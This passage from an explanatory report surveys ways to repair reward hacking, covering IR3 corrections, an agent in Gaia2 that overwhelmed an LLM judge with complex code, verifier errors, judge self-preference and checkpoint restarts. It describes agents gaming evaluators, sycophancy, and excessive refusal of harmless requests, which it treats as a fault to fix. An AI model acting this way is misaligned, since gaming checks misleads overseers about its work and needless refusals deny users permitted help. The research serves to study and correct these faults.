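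- *Constrained optimisation* maximises the clean part while keeping the average exploited part below a limit.
- *Distillation* has the agent write 16 answers to each prompt, selects the best one after subtraction, and trains the agent to imitate it.

Subtraction can overcorrect. In this example it favours the short answer, although the long one is slightly better by the clean score.

### Results and limits of IR3

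Beigi and colleagues tested the repairs on three faults: a general gap between the score and that of a second reward model used as ground truth, a bias towards length, and excessive caution that made the agent refuse harmless requests. The table gives results for the first and third. InfoRM is an existing method for making reward models less sensitive to irrelevant features.

| Method | True reward | Score minus true reward | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests refused |
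|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RLHF | 3.52 | 1.86 | 23.4% | 89.8% |
| InfoRM | 3.95 | 1.08 | 14.5% | 90.5% |
| Clean reward | 4.21 | 0.62 | 10.8% | 90.8% |
| Adversarial shaping | 4.38 | 0.41 | 8.2% | 91.2% |
| Constrained optimisation | 4.35 | 0.45 | 8.8% | 90.9% |
| Distillation | 4.12 | 0.71 | 11.5% | 90.2% |

The score is the sum of the first two columns. It fell from 5.38 under ordinary RLHF to 4.79 with adversarial shaping, while the true reward rose by 0.86, so a company that looked only at the reward model's score would have rejected this repair.

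Distillation closed about four-fifths as much of the gap as adversarial shaping did. For a 7-billion-parameter model, it took 5 to 10 GPU-hours, compared with 20 to 50 for the reinforcement learning methods.

The reconstruction was fairly accurate. Across five known reward models, the reconstructed scores had a rank correlation of 0.81 to 0.89 with the originals. When Beigi and colleagues trained new agents on the reconstructed rewards, GPT-4 preferred their answers to the original agents' answers 46% to 49% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

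Two of the paper's headline claims have less support. It claims to identify exploited features with over 90% precision, but its detection table instead reports how often IR3's score put an exploited answer and an honest one in the right order, which was 86% to 91% of the time. The paper also claims that the repairs kept the agent's abilities within 3% of the original, but the knowledge and mathematics scores it reports are for the agents trained on reconstructed rewards, not the repaired agents.

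IR3 needs about 100 to 500 examples of the exploit, so it is poorly suited to finding exploits that nobody suspects. It also detects only what changed during RLHF, because its network does not learn to reward a habit that was equally common before and after. In the models that Yang and colleagues tested, most of the sycophancy was present before preference training, so IR3 would probably miss it.

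The experiments did not test whether the repair would last inside a feedback loop. IR3 changes the agent's weights but leaves the faulty reward model and its comparisons in place, and Beigi and colleagues do not report resuming training with them.

### Patching an evaluator that an agent exploits

When developers know exactly how an agent exploits an evaluator, a small change may be enough to stop it. *Gaia2* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for agents, describes an agent trained against an LLM judge. On search tasks, the agent learned to put increasingly complex code into its outputs, which overwhelmed the judge and led it to accept wrong results. The developers added a general check on style, which prevented further hacking of that kind in follow-up experiments. The paper gives no hacking rates and does not report whether the agent in those experiments had already learned the exploit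 when they began. If it had not, the experiments tested prevention rather than repair.

Finding the exploit requires evidence from outside the evaluator. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a study of training with automatic checks, concludes that the training record alone cannot reveal a verifier's errors. If a verifier accepts 90 answers out of 100, its log looks the same whether 90 or 40 of them are right.

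The paper proposes auditing some responses for correctness and using the results to correct the training. In an experiment with a language model, the verifier's reward rose while correctness fell, until the correction reversed this trend. The method changes how the agent learns from the verifier but can leave the verifier's flaw in place, so the same divergence could presumably return without the audits.

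### Reducing a judge's preference for its own answers

Retraining an LLM judge can also reduce a general bias. In *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, Schaffelder and Gatt (2025) fine-tuned two Llama 3.1 models (8 and 70 billion parameters) on answers to general questions. The answers came from people, from Llama models only, or from a mixture of models. Each fine-tuned model then judged pairs of news summaries, seeing every pair in both orders to cancel any preference for position.

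For each pair, the judge divided one point between the summaries according to how likely it was to choose each. *Self-preference* is the average score of summaries by the judge's original model minus the average for other sources. If that model's summaries averaged 0.65 and the others 0.45, self-preference would be 0.20. *Preference for synthetic text* is the average for summaries by all the language models minus the average for those by people. The ranges cover answers from small, medium and large models.

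| Fine-tuning data | Self-preference, 8B | Self-preference, 70B | Preference for synthetic text, 8B | Preference for synthetic text, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.258 | 0.238 | 0.558 | 0.620 |
| Llama answers | 0.193 | 0.122 to 0.179 | 0.368 | 0.598 to 0.613 |
| Answers from several models | 0.159 | 0.115 to 0.126 | 0.309 | 0.488 to 0.613 |
| Human answers | −0.013 | 0.060 | −0.013 | 0.498 |

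Human data reduced self-preference the most in both judges. It had much less effect on the larger judge's preference for synthetic text, which dropped by only a fifth. A mixture of answers from small models reduced that preference slightly more. Replacing a judge's preference for its own work with a preference for machine-written text in general would not help much if the agent under review is another language model.

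The change may have to do with familiarity. Earlier research cited by Schaffelder and Gatt found that self-preference is stronger for text that is more predictable to the model. Predictability is commonly measured by *perplexity*, roughly the number of equally likely next words the model is choosing between, so lower values mean more predictable text. Before fine-tuning, the 8-billion-parameter model had a median perplexity of 1.32 on its own answers and 7.04 on human ones. Training on human text makes a model write less like it did before, which may weaken its preference for its old style. The summaries in the test came from the original models, so the results do not show whether a repaired judge would favour text in its new style.

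A bias near zero also does not prove that a judge is good. After training on human data, the smaller judge gave every source a nearly identical average score. The judge may have been fair and the sources equally good, or it may have lost the ability to distinguish between summaries. Comparing its choices with expert ratings would help to separate these explanations. Expert ratings would also show how much of the original preference for synthetic text was a mistake, since some of the human summaries may have been worse.

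As a side effect, the repair by fine-tuning on human answers weakened the models' safeguards against harmful requests and lowered the quality of their output. Schaffelder and Gatt used the human answers as ordinary training examples, without labels marking good and bad summaries, so a dataset designed for judging might work better.

### How long a repaired evaluator stays accurate

A repaired evaluator is accurate only for the behaviour its developers tested it on. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robots, explains that training an agent against a verifier moves the agent's behaviour towards cases where the verifier is wrong. A one-time correction therefore stops working after the next round of training.

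Suppose a verifier wrongly accepts 2% of a robot's failures, all from one camera angle. Its overall error rate is low, but if the robot learns to work at that angle, the verifier may accept most of its failures. A developer who corrects the verifier's errors at that angle has to check it again after further training, because the robot may find another angle with the same problem.

The survey recommends testing the verifier at every checkpoint against a panel of other verifiers and a set of recordings with known outcomes that were not used to build it. But in Zhou's experiments, an agent learned errors that were also accepted by a judge it had not trained against, so agreement within a panel cannot replace the known outcomes.

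### Restarting from an earlier checkpoint

In Wolf and colleagues' experiments, agents that had overoptimised in early rounds did not recover when trained with newer reward models, but agents that restarted from their original weights kept improving.

Restarting from a *checkpoint*, a copy of the agent saved during training, could preserve more of what the agent had learned. Suppose the telephone company trains its chatbot for 10,000 steps and later finds that answers began to lengthen at step 6,000. Restarting from step 5,000 with a corrected reward model would take 5,000 steps, half as many as starting from the beginning. But the agent may have begun to favour long answers before the change was visible in the average length, in which case the checkpoint already contains part of the habit.

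A developer could compare several checkpoints by training a copy of each for a short time. *RHyVE* (2026) uses a similar procedure in simulated control tasks to choose between reward functions written by a language model. It copies the agent and the rest of its training state at a checkpoint, trains one copy on each candidate reward, and scores all the copies on the same measure of success. The researchers also vary the length of these trials, because the reward that looks best after a short trial may not be the best after a longer one.

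The total steps needed for the comparison are the number of checkpoints times the number of rewards times the steps per trial. With five checkpoints, three candidate rewards and 500 steps per trial, the telephone company's comparison would take 7,500 steps, more than the restart. With only one corrected reward model to test, it would take 2,500. RHyVE shows how to run such a comparison, but its experiments concern choosing a reward rather than recovering from an exploit, so they don't show how often an earlier checkpoint would restore good behaviour.

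A restart also resets only the agent, so comparisons and example replies collected after step 5,000 would still contain long answers unless the company removed them.

### Cleaning the data and repairing everything together

Deleting a bad example does not undo what other models have learned from it. Pu and colleagues distinguish a note in a memory file, which a developer can edit or exclude, from information that training has merged into a model's weights. After cleaning a memory, the developer has to check whether copies still influence the agent, and correcting weights also requires checking any models derived from them.

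Developers can also keep errors out of the training data when they train a new model on an older model's answers. They can select the answers with a better check than the one that failed, though this does not repair the older model.

Pu and colleagues propose future work comparing cleanup that removes only the original contaminated item with cleanup that also removes everything derived from it. The comparison would measure both later harm and whether normal service recovers, since a system could avoid causing harm by refusing every request. They also cite another survey that found limited evidence of successful repair across successive versions of a system.

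None of the studies described here repaired the agent, the evaluator and the stored data together and then let the loop run again. OpenAI came close in the goblin case, but it published no results from a model trained entirely after its fixes.
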